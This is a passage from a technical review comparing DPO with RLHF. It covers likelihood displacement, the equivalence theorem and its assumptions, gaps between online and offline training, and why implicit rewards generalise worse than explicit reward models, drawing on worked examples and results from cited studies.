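Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, go further and argue that the DPO loss itself can lead to displacement. The loss can also be derived from an altered RLHF objective that penalises departures from the reference model only on responses in the dataset. Under that objective, the best policy gives each of these responses at most $1/e$, or about 37 per cent, of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the data has at least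 as high a reward. This condition is easy to meet because the data usually contains only two responses per prompt. Training does not have to end at such a policy, because the ordinary objective leads to the same loss, but nothing in the loss rules it out.

Whether this displacement is harmful depends on what the chosen response is for. In the original recipe, the chosen response is only the better of two attempts by the model, so a policy that shifts probability from both to something better has improved. Yuan and colleagues accept that the ideal behaviour is unclear in this case. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success at general instruction following that displacement may often be benign there. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) links displacement to the lack of normalisation in the implicit reward and finds it concentrated on outlier tokens. A large fall in a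 response's total log-probability may therefore come from a few tokens.

A fall in the chosen response's probability matters more when that response is one the model should give, such as a correct solution, a demonstration by a stronger model or a refusal. Checking only the chosen response's probability would still miss some failures. Jian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on correct and incorrect answers to 11 × 12, leaving the model's most likely answer out of the data. The correct answers gained probability and the incorrect ones lost it, as intended, but the omitted answer also gained probability. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, DPO can reinforce it even when the chosen responses gain probability.

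### Remedies and their results

Some remedies change the data. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of their refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This raised refusal rates more than keeping all the pairs and adding a supervised term that directly rewards the chosen response. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but refusal rates fell when they kept more. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of models avoided displacement without filtering.

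Some later work disputes the need to discard 85 per cent or more of a dataset. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that a pair unsuited to a margin loss may still carry useful local information. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) proposes MixDPO, which presents pairs in a planned order and keeps the difficult ones. With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, MixDPO outperformed two versions of DPO with added terms that protect the chosen response. That test measured general quality, so it does not show that keeping similar refusals would be safe.

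Ren and Sutherland instead fine-tuned the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones would no longer be improbable when DPO pushed them down. Before DPO, this made the model slightly worse than the standard one, with its answers winning 47 per cent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four epochs of DPO, its answers won 69 per cent of comparisons with ChatGPT as judge and 60 per cent with Claude 3. After six epochs, these win rates fell to 67 and 54 per cent.

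Other remedies change the loss. In the TL;DR runs of Yuan and colleagues, the four losses with an explicit term for the chosen response all raised its log-probability. Pipano and colleagues derive SquaredPO, a loss that divides beta by the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. If a chosen response falls to half its reference probability, its effective beta doubles, which counteracts a further fall. When used to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO. *ACPO* (2026) applies different constraints to the chosen and rejected responses in models that handle images and text. The chosen reward dropped markedly after step 1,000 under DPO but remained fairly steady under ACPO, which also produced a slightly larger margin.

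Yuan and colleagues outline an update that divides each gradient by its norm. In the example with squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the chosen log-probability would then rise by 0.33 and the rejected one would fall by 0.5, instead of falling by 1 and 4. Jian and colleagues combine supervised fine-tuning and DPO in a bilevel problem, where one optimisation is nested inside another. The inner one uses fine-tuning to find a good starting point. The outer one minimises the DPO loss plus a penalty that applies when the rejected gradient has the larger norm, because a small step cannot lower the chosen log-probability if the chosen gradient is larger. Jian and colleagues report better reasoning accuracy than with standard DPO.

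*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. It proposes using an existing technique that favours flatter regions of the loss, and its theory predicts that the technique will reduce squeezing.

Yan and colleagues found that protecting the chosen response has a limit. They tested Flex-DPO, which gives the rejected response its own beta so that developers can slow the fall in that response's probability. Flex-DPO did better than DPO, IPO and another variant on the mathematics problems. In a poetry task with the chosen beta at 0.1, however, lowering the rejected beta below about 0.08 brought no consistent improvement. They warn that with a very small rejected beta, the method resembles supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and the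 model learns less from comparing the two responses.

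## The case that DPO and reward-model training reach the same solution

Rafailov and colleagues argue that, with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, DPO produces exactly the policy that RLHF aims for. Displacement and squeezing do not show whether this is true, because they occur during training, usually on data that covers few of the possible responses. If Rafailov and colleagues are right, any lasting difference between the methods must come from a departure from these ideal conditions, and the practical question is which departure matters most.

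### The equivalence theorem

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same judgements under the Bradley–Terry model and have the same optimal policy. The theorem has two conditions: the reference model must give every response a probability above zero, and beta must be above zero. Each class of equivalent rewards then contains exactly one reward of the form

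$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ may be any policy at all. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class gives it, as in the derivation of DPO. To see that there is only one, suppose two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ have log-ratio rewards that differ by $f(x)$. Then $\pi' = \pi\, e^{f(x)/\beta}$. Both policies sum to 1 over all responses, so $f(x)$ must be zero. In the earlier toy case, rewards of 6 and 5 would reduce to the same log-ratios as rewards of 1 and 0.

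The log-ratio form can therefore express every pattern of preferences that an explicit reward model can. To conclude that the two methods reach the same policy, we must also assume that the judgements follow the Bradley–Terry model for some true reward, that the data include enough comparisons of all the responses, that the models can represent the solution, and that training finds it. Under these conditions, the loss is lowest when the predicted preference probabilities match the real ones. The explicit reward model then recovers the true reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt, and reinforcement learning on that reward produces the optimal policy $\pi^*$. DPO minimises the same loss over log-ratio rewards, and the only one that matches the real probabilities is the log-ratio of $\pi^*$.

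### Dropping the assumptions about the data and the reference model

The theorem's two conditions, that the reference model gives every response a positive probability and that beta is above zero, are easy to meet. A softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every response has one too. If a response had zero reference probability, the KL penalty would prevent RLHF from using it too. If beta were zero, every implicit reward would be zero, while RLHF would put all its probability on the highest-scoring responses.

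The Bradley–Terry assumption is more doubtful. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, point out that under this assumption the best policy need not depend on how developers choose the responses to compare, but that this no longer holds for general preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent and B to C 90 per cent. No Bradley–Terry scores fit these figures, because A's win rate over B and B's over C would imply that A beats C 93 per cent of the time. The loss is lowest when each response's predicted average win rate against the sampled responses equals its actual average, so the fitted scores rank responses by that average. If A, B and C are equally common in the data, and a response compared with itself counts as a tie, A averages 57 per cent and B averages 60, so B ranks first even though people prefer A to B. If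 A and B each make up 45 per cent of the sampled responses and C makes up 10, A averages 55.5 per cent and B 49.5, so A ranks first.

This failure affects both methods equally if they use the same pairs, because they minimise the same loss. Their results can differ once one method is trained on newly collected comparisons.

Preference data that covers the possible answers poorly is a more direct threat to the equivalence. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes DPO's solution set as a superset of RLHF's and advises against using DPO when coverage is poor. Suppose responses A, B and C are equally likely under the reference model, beta is 1, and the data compares only A with B, with A winning 73 per cent of the time. The DPO loss fixes only the ratio of A's probability to B's, at 2.7. Probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 for A, B and C therefore minimise the loss,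 but so do 0.07, 0.03 and 0.90. An explicit reward model has to give C a score too. If all its scores must lie between 0 and 1, fitting the data gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, and optimising against the scores with the KL penalty gives C a probability between 0.21 and 0.42. This range depends on the limit on the scores, which the preference data does not supply.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the two methods share an objective only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. That requires the reference model's log-odds for the chosen response to exceed $-\Delta r/\beta$, where $\Delta r$ is the true reward gap. Otherwise, the paper argues, the DPO loss can fall while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability.

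Their equations weaken this as an argument against a shared optimum. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 20 times as probable as the chosen one, so the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are about −3. With a reward gap of 1 and beta at 0.5, the RLHF optimum adds 2 to the log-odds, which brings them to −1 and leaves the rejected response 2.7 times as probable. The minimum of the DPO loss under the true preference probabilities is also at −1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the rejected response remains more probable under RLHF in this case, but regard that as the correct trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. They also argue that DPO's gradient weakens before the policy corrects its ranking, but the pair weight shrinks in the same way for an explicit reward model. Their example is a good reason to distrust a poor reference model under either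 method.

### Why a reward model cannot add information

Most proofs of equivalence assume plentiful data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that holds for any number of preference pairs, however well they cover the possible responses. The proof assumes exact optimisation and, crucially, that the reward models and the policies can express the same set of reward functions. A policy's reward for a response is defined here as the sum of the log-probabilities the policy assigns to the response's tokens.

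In the simplest case there is no reference model, and the second stage of RLHF maximises reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Let $\log\hat\pi$ be the reward that best fits the pairs. The second stage then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \hat\pi(y\mid x)\big] + H(\pi) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

which is largest when $\pi$ equals $\hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning therefore returns the policy that direct training on the pairs would have produced. With a reference model, the proof also requires the best unrestricted policies to lie within the set that the network can represent.

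This is consistent with the warnings about coverage. In the example with three responses, a reward model from a matched class could give C any score, so RLHF would have the same range of solutions as DPO. Gaps in coverage make the methods differ only if something limits the scores of unseen responses in one method but not the other.

Swamy and colleagues argue from information theory that the two-stage route can lose information about human preferences but cannot add any. A reward model is a function of the preference pairs, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot contain more information about those preferences than the pairs do. The policy's new responses contain no human judgements, and the reward model that labels them was trained on the original pairs.

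They then tested this on a task where the conditions nearly held. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, starting the policies and reward models from the same fine-tuned model and training them on the same preference data. For the second stage they used online DPO instead of a different reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy generated 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. Online and offline DPO used the same hyperparameters and the same number of gradient steps from the shared starting model.

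Online DPO still had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO with GPT-4o as judge, and the gap stayed about the same across preference datasets of different sizes. A round of online DPO also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, without any further human labels. The model improved even on a likelihood objective with a KL penalty, which both methods should optimise in theory. This last result does not depend on the judge, and it suggests that offline training had not found the best policy for its own objective.

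### Why the two-stage route might still win

Swamy and colleagues consider several explanations for the gap between online and offline training, and find evidence that most of them do not fully explain it. One is that offline DPO does not keep the policy close to the reference model. They cite a proof that offline methods need better coverage for this reason, but note that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO does not close the whole gap, and that their own online and offline runs used the same form of regularisation. Another is that extra samples make optimisation easier even when they contain no new information, but nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely raised the win rate.

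One proposed explanation for why the two methods can reach different solutions in practice is that checking an answer can be easier than writing one. If a good summary is easier to recognise than to produce, the preference pairs may be enough to learn a simple reward function but not enough to learn the policy directly. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. The equivalence theorem compares exact optima, while this explanation is about which solution a network finds from limited data, so both can be true.

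Some evidence supports this explanation. When Swamy and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of several summaries, one much smaller than the policy did about as well as one of the same size, and a larger one did not do discernibly better. The advantage of online training also nearly disappeared on two tasks designed to make checking as hard as writing. The explanation also predicts that this advantage will vanish with unlimited data, but it showed no sign of shrinking at the dataset sizes they tried. They infer that learning the policy directly would need far more preference pairs than exist for summarisation, so that prediction remains untested.

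Writing a correct response is harder to learn than recognising one, partly because a policy chooses one token at a time. Suppose a response has an opening and an ending, and the reward is 1 for a correct ending and 0 otherwise. The reference model reaches a correct ending 90 per cent of the time after opening X and 10 per cent after opening Y. With beta at 1, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each opening by a factor proportional to the average of $e^r$ over its endings, which is 2.55 for X and 1.17 for Y. This raises the odds of X against Y by a factor of 2.2, although the opening itself earns no reward. An explicit reward model only has to recognise a correct ending, while DPO also has to learn how likely the reference model is to reach one after each opening.

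### When a model cannot represent the solution

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that the networks can represent the solution. They first assume infinite data and exact optimisation, so that only the limits of the models matter. They judge a policy by the value of the RLHF objective under the true reward.

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the optimum | Outcome with exact optimisation |
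|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good and sometimes better |
| No | No, with the same reward functions available | RLHF and offline DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, with one class of reward functions larger | Either method can win |

A three-response example from their proofs shows how the second and third cases arise. Responses A and B have a true reward of 1 and C has a reward of 0, with equal reference probabilities and beta at 0.1. The policy network can only give C a score halfway between those of A and B, so raising A above C pushes B below C by the same amount. The comparisons with C favour raising A and raising B equally, so the DPO loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. DPO therefore leaves the probabilities at one third each, with a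 value of 0.67.

RLHF has the same restricted policy, but its reward model gives C a low score. The second stage can put nearly all the probability on A, or nearly all on B, which gives a value of about 0.89. DPO does worse because it is trained to predict every comparison, including those between responses that a good policy would rarely produce.

If we restrict the reward model instead of the policy, the result reverses. The reward model gives all three responses the same score, so the second stage has nothing to optimise and stays at 0.67. An unrestricted policy trained with DPO recovers the true ranking and reaches 0.96.

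Fresh samples do not always fix such a mismatch. In a version that Shi and colleagues compute with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, online DPO stops at the same inferior policy as offline DPO, even when they choose the samples to bring its objective closer to RLHF's. When they change the rewards to 24, 12 and 0 and restrict the reward model in the same way as the policy, online DPO beats both offline DPO and RLHF.

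Shi and colleagues checked the pattern with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on safety prompts. They used an existing harmlessness-scoring model as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers, and to weaken the reward model, they trained only its output layer and last block. RLHF did better than online DPO with the weak policy and the exact reward, and worse with the strong policy and the weak reward model. RLHF also did worse when both were weak, which they attribute to the reward model being more limited than the policy. In a comparison without these restrictions, RLHF gained a clear advantage as they increased the scale of the reward.

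These experiments confirm the direction the theory predicts, but they don't show how often each case occurs in practice. Shi and colleagues expect a policy to be weaker than a reward model of the same size, because the policy has to represent the token-by-token target described above.

### How many preference pairs each method needs

With limited data, DPO and reward-model training can differ even if both networks could represent the solution. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the model writes two tokens, each with $d$ numerical features. Only $k$ of the first token's features affect the reward directly, so the reward model's target for that token has few non-zero entries. The policy's target also includes the expected value of the second token, which the construction spreads over all $d$ features.

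For $n$ preference pairs, they bound the mean squared error in the estimated reward differences:

$$\text{reward model: } \tilde{O}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}}\right), \qquad \text{DPO: } \Omega\!\left(\frac{d}{n}\right)$$

Up to constants, the first expression is an upper bound on the reward model's error and the second is a lower bound on DPO's. For example, suppose there are 10,000 features, only 10 of them matter, and the constants are 1.

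| Preference pairs | Reward-model bound | DPO bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.068 | 0.500 |
| 100,000 | 0.030 | 0.100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0096 | 0.0100 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0010 |

The bounds show that the reward model has the smaller error only when $n$ is below about $d^2/(k\log d)$, which is 1.1 million pairs here. Above that, DPO's lower bound falls below the reward model's upper bound, so the bounds no longer determine which method has the smaller error. For the quality of the final policy, the reward model's upper bound scales as $(k\log d/n)^{1/4}$ and DPO's lower bound as $d/n$, both multiplied by factors that depend on the data. Without those factors, the separation would end at about 48,000 pairs.

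The reward model's better rate also depends on the training method. Shi and colleagues penalise the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, which pushes most of them to zero. The bound they quote for ordinary maximum likelihood, which lacks this penalty, is proportional to $d/n$, like DPO's lower bound. A true reward that depends on few features therefore helps only if training favours such rewards. Developers do not usually add this penalty to neural reward models, so the argument applies to them only if ordinary training similarly favours simple functions. Swamy and colleagues' explanation relies on the same assumption.

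Shi and colleagues did find a difference in the expected direction, and this finding does not depend on the exact rates. They trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs labelled for general quality or safety. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label.

Other assumptions can favour DPO. Shi and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis by Nika and colleagues (2024), in which RLHF has a statistical error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ and DPO one of order $d/(\beta n)$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of preference pairs. DPO's term is smaller once $n$ exceeds $d/\beta^2$, or 100 pairs per feature when $\beta$ is 0.1. The analysis assumes that rewards are linear in the features and measures policies by reward alone, without the KL penalty.

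### Comparisons of trained models

The first comparisons favoured DPO. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for RLHF with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58 per cent of direct comparisons. On news articles, which neither model had seen in training, the win rate against human-written summaries was 36 per cent for DPO and 26 per cent for PPO. DPO also did better in another of the 2023 experiments, on the sentiment of film reviews, but Shi and colleagues suggest that this was because the reward model was weak. By 2024, academic and industry comparisons mostly favoured methods that train on fresh samples.

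Later work tested DPO and reinforcement learning with equal access to fresh samples. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on user requests and on mathematics problems. For the requests, an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored several responses to each prompt, and DPO used the best and worst as a pair. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and DPO used one correct and one incorrect response. Offline DPO used responses that the starting model wrote before training, while the other DPO runs used responses from a regularly updated model. The study compared these runs with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each response against the average of its group.

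The first two result columns show scores on two instruction-following tests, AlpacaEval (judged by GPT-4) and Arena-Hard (judged by GPT-4o). The last column shows the percentage of correct answers on the mathematics test Math500.

| Training | Response-writing model updated | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
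| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 steps | – | – | 58.9 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 | – |
| Online DPO | Every step | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | Every step | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 30 points on AlpacaEval, 12 on Arena-Hard and 5 on Math500. The differences between online DPO and GRPO were smaller, and neither method was better on every test. The DPO loss itself is therefore unlikely to be the cause of offline DPO's poor results. On mathematics, the responses also didn't need to come from the latest version of the model, since updating the model that generated them every 100 steps was enough.

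The AlpacaEval scores probably exaggerate the improvement in general ability. Athene-RM-8B gives higher rewards to long answers, and responses grew longer during online training on user requests. Online DPO on those requests also lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. AlpacaEval corrects for length, and Lanchantin and colleagues used a length-normalised reward to choose among saved models, but neither step would reveal the loss in mathematics.

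### Separating the reward model from the fresh samples

Comparisons between offline DPO and RLHF usually change both the reward model and the freshness of the responses. Lanchantin and colleagues held the scorer constant by using the same reward model or checking program to label the responses in the offline and online runs. The mathematics experiment is the cleaner of the two because its scorer is a program that was not trained on preference pairs, so the 5-point gain cannot come from a learned reward model generalising better than DPO's implicit one.

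One difference other than freshness may remain. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model fixed in some DPO runs and updated it in others. Each update loosens the hold of the original model. If every round reaches its exact optimum and becomes the next reference, the policy after $t$ rounds is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{t\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so two rounds have the same effect as a single round with half the beta. Part of an online gain could therefore come from a weaker penalty. In Swamy and colleagues' main comparison this cannot be the explanation, because online and offline DPO started from the same model and used it as the reference.

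Swamy and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to isolating the effect of the reward model. The starting model wrote all the summaries for a new dataset, and GPT-4o chose the winner in each pair. They trained one model directly on these pairs. For another, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, used it to label new summaries from the starting model, and trained on those. The two models performed about equally, so using the reward model's labels brought little benefit when the summaries came from the same source. Performance rose when they instead sampled summaries from the model that had finished offline DPO and labelled those with the reward model.

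The gain thus appeared when the reward model scored responses from an improved policy, and the original pairs did not contain those responses. This also limits the argument from information theory. Even if the pairs contain all the available information about human preferences, a network that trains on them once does not necessarily extract it. In this experiment the second round also used the improved policy as its reference, so a looser penalty may have contributed to the gain.

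Training on fresh samples also has risks. Chen and colleagues prove that a policy that repeatedly trains on its own samples and updates its reference model can oscillate when preferences are cyclic (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), and can collapse towards a few responses when preferences follow a strong consistent order. Lanchantin and colleagues measured a related effect in their online mathematics runs, where the next-token distributions became much more concentrated. However, the chosen responses did not lose much probability in those runs, and adding a loss term to protect them did not help.

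The scorer's quality matters because it labels every new response, and explicit reward models have an advantage here. Swamy and colleagues trained three scorers from the same starting model on the same data. On held-out pairs, an explicit reward model was the most accurate, followed by a policy's log-probability without a reference model, and then DPO's log-ratio. The explicit model was also the best at choosing among new summaries. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also reports that explicit preference models classify newly generated responses more accurately than DPO's implicit one. It found that iterative DPO, which uses an explicit model to label new responses, consistently beats offline DPO.

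## The case that DPO learns wording where a reward model learns meaning

An explicit reward model often ranks unfamiliar responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward does, even when both start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin and colleagues argue that this is because an explicit reward model generalises through hidden representations, which tend to reflect what a text means, while the implicit reward depends more on the particular tokens in a response. If so, a model trained with DPO could learn to favour the chosen answers in its data but not paraphrases of them.

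The argument concerns how well a DPO-trained policy ranks responses. It does not directly address how well the policy writes them, although a policy that ranks unfamiliar responses poorly may also write worse ones.

### The gap in ranking accuracy

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the broadest early measurement of the gap in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy for each combination of three instruction-tuned models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) and three preference datasets (UltraFeedback, Anthropic's dialogue data HH-RLHF, and Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers). They counted how often each scored the chosen response above the rejected one, on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets. The table averages these percentages over the three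 models.

| Training data | Same dataset, explicit | Same dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 77.7 | 79.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 71.6 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 63.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 80.5 | 78.8 | 67.9 | 65.4 |

On the dataset used for training, the explicit reward model won 52 per cent of the comparisons, which is no real advantage. On the other datasets it won more than 90 per cent. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward trailed there by 3 points on average and by 7 at most. The average gap was smaller for Gemma-7B (1.4 points) than for Gemma-2B (3.7).

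They also ran two tests with Gemma-2B that each changed one thing between training and testing. In the first, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the second, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had two Llama-3-8B models write new responses, which GPT-4 compared. The implicit reward was less accurate in both tests.

Training with the weaker scorer also improved the model less. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO, in which Gemma-2B wrote eight responses to each prompt and a scorer picked the best and worst as a new pair. The model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1 per cent to 13.9 per cent with the explicit reward model as scorer, and to 11.1 per cent with the implicit reward.

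### One training step and an unseen response

To find the cause of the gap, Razin and colleagues calculate how a single gradient step on one preference pair changes the reward of another response. For a small step, the change equals the learning rate times the pair weight times the inner product between the gradient of the other response's reward and the gradient of the pair's margin.

They simplify the calculation by freezing the network that computes the hidden representations and training only the last layer, which is the vector $u$ in the explicit reward model and the set of token vectors in the language model. This simplification is plausible because reward models built on a frozen network have performed competitively.

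Let $\bar y$ be the unseen response and $\bar x$ its prompt. In the explicit model, the gradient of a score with respect to $u$ is just the hidden representation, so the reward changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\,\sigma(-m)\,\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_c} - h_{x,y_r}\rangle$$

The tokens of the unseen response affect this change only through its hidden representation. If that representation aligns better with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's, the reward rises, even if the responses share no words.

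For the implicit reward, the change is approximately

$$\Delta \hat r(\bar x,\bar y) \approx \eta\,\beta^2\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[A(y_c) - A(y_r)\big], \qquad A(v) = \sum_{k}\sum_{l} \rho_{k,l}(v)\,\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\, h_{x,v_{<l}}\rangle$$

Here $k$ runs over the positions of the unseen response and $l$ over those of the training response $v$. Each $h$ represents the prompt and the part of the response before that position. One factor of beta comes from the gradient of the loss and the other from the definition of the reward. The formula still contains inner products of hidden representations, but it multiplies each of them by a coefficient that depends on the tokens:

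$$\rho_{k,l}(v) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_l] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x, v_{<l}) - \pi(v_l \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \sum_t \pi(t \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k})\,\pi(t \mid x, v_{<l})$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. The next two subtract the probability of each token in the other's context, and the final sum measures how much the two next-token distributions overlap.

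When the tokens match, the coefficient cannot be negative, so a chosen response tends to raise the reward of another response that uses the same token in a similar context. The coefficient can be negative when the tokens differ, most likely when each token would have been plausible in the other's place, as with many synonyms. For example, training a model to say "yes" after "the answer is" can lower the reward of "sure" there, because the two words compete for probability. Likewise, training it against "no" can raise the reward of "nope".

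### One-word answers to the same prompt

The effect is easiest to see when every response is one token long. Suppose "Yes" is the chosen response and "No" is the rejected one. Both follow the same prompt, so the model computes their probabilities from the same hidden representation. The training step adds a multiple of that representation to the vector for "Yes" and subtracts the same multiple from the vector for "No".

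If we call the resulting rise in the logit of "Yes" one unit, the logit of "No" falls by one unit and the other logits don't change. The logarithm of the softmax denominator rises by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 units, so the change in each token's log-probability is the change in its logit minus 0.3 units. Multiplying these log-probability changes by beta gives the changes in the implicit reward. For the explicit model, suppose the hidden representations of the prompt with each answer are (1, 0) for "Yes", (−1, 0) for "No", (0.8, 0.5) for "Sure" and (−0.9, 0.4) for "Nope". The two columns of changes use different units.

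| Answer | Probability before | Change in log-probability | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (chosen) | 0.5 | +0.7 | +2.0 |
| No (rejected) | 0.2 | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| Sure | 0.1 | −0.3 | +1.6 |
| Nope | 0.1 | −0.3 | −1.8 |

The explicit reward of "Sure" rises and that of "Nope" falls, because the invented representations place each near the answer it resembles. The implicit reward falls by 0.3 for both. In the general formula, the terms that involve a token's own probability cancel for every token other than "Yes" and "No", leaving 0.2 − 0.5. The sign of the shift depends on the starting probabilities of "Yes" and "No" rather than on the meaning of the unseen answer. If "Yes" had started at 0.2 and "No" at 0.5, every unseen answer would have gained 0.3.

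Razin and colleagues prove that more training does not help under these conditions. Their theorem assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed, all responses are one token long, both kinds of model can rank every training pair correctly, and the learning rate is small enough for gradient descent to converge. Both models then fit the training pairs perfectly. But on pairs of tokens that never occurred as responses in training, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 0.5, because training never changes those tokens' vectors and the softmax denominator cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. The implicit reward therefore gives both answers the same score, which counts as half a correct ranking.

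The explicit model can do better. Its vector $u$ converges in direction to the maximum-margin separator, the shortest vector that scores every chosen response at least 1 above the rejected response in its pair. Training the implicit reward is also a logistic regression on separable data, so in both cases the pairs with the smallest margins eventually set the direction. After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every unseen pair that the separator ranks correctly. The number of such pairs depends on how the language model represents the responses. If its representation of "Sure" were closer to that of "No" than to that of "Yes", the explicit reward would generalise in the wrong direction.

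The exact tie between "Sure" and "Nope" depends on freezing the representations. An ordinary DPO step also changes the hidden representation, which is how "Yes" gained probability in the displacement experiments when training favoured "No" over "Never". Razin and colleagues leave out some terms of the full change in reward because those terms depend on the network's architecture, and they rely on experiments to show that the omitted terms do not reverse the result.

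The theorem also covers only unseen responses. Im and Li (2025) proved under similar conditions that an implicit reward can generalise well to new prompts if the responses stay the same. Responses of realistic length fall between the two cases, since they nearly always share some tokens with the training data.

### A test with reworded answers

In their first test of the theory, Razin and colleagues trained all the weights of four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 80 prompts from the Persona dataset for 50 epochs. Every chosen response agreed with the prompt's statement (for example, "In my view, the answer is yes"), and every rejected one disagreed (for example, "My judgement: no"). Each response came from a set of four hand-written sentences.

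Both kinds of reward ranked the original sentences perfectly, including on 40 new prompts. Razin and colleagues then replaced the sentences with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2 per cent correctly on both training and test prompts. Other learning rates and values of beta gave similar results.

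The 2 per cent figure is far worse than the theorem's 50 per cent because the implicit rewards put nearly every reworded pair in the wrong order. Negative coefficients in the general formula allow such reversals, but the choice of sentences may also have contributed. Both reworded agreeing answers begin with "My", which also opens two of the rejected training sentences. DPO would have made "My" less probable as an opening word and so lowered the reward of the agreeing answers. None of the reworded disagreeing answers begins with a word that opened a training sentence. If one shared word can reverse a scorer's ranking, the scorer is relying on wording. However, with so few sentences, the 2 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often rewording would reverse a ranking in general.

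### Tests on chat, mathematics and code

In the larger experiments, Razin and colleagues used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They trained each on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs or on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of preferences between mathematical solutions. Both kinds of reward ranked more than 99 per cent of the training pairs correctly, so any difference on other pairs comes from how they generalise.

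For the tests, GPT-4.1 reworded the UltraFeedback responses or translated them into French or Spanish. In a manual check, 39 of 40 rewordings kept the original meaning. Other test pairs came from RewardMATH and from the mathematics and code parts of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over the six models.

| Test pairs | Trained on UltraFeedback: explicit | Trained on UltraFeedback: implicit | Trained on RewardMATH: explicit | Trained on RewardMATH: implicit |
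|---|---|---|---|---|
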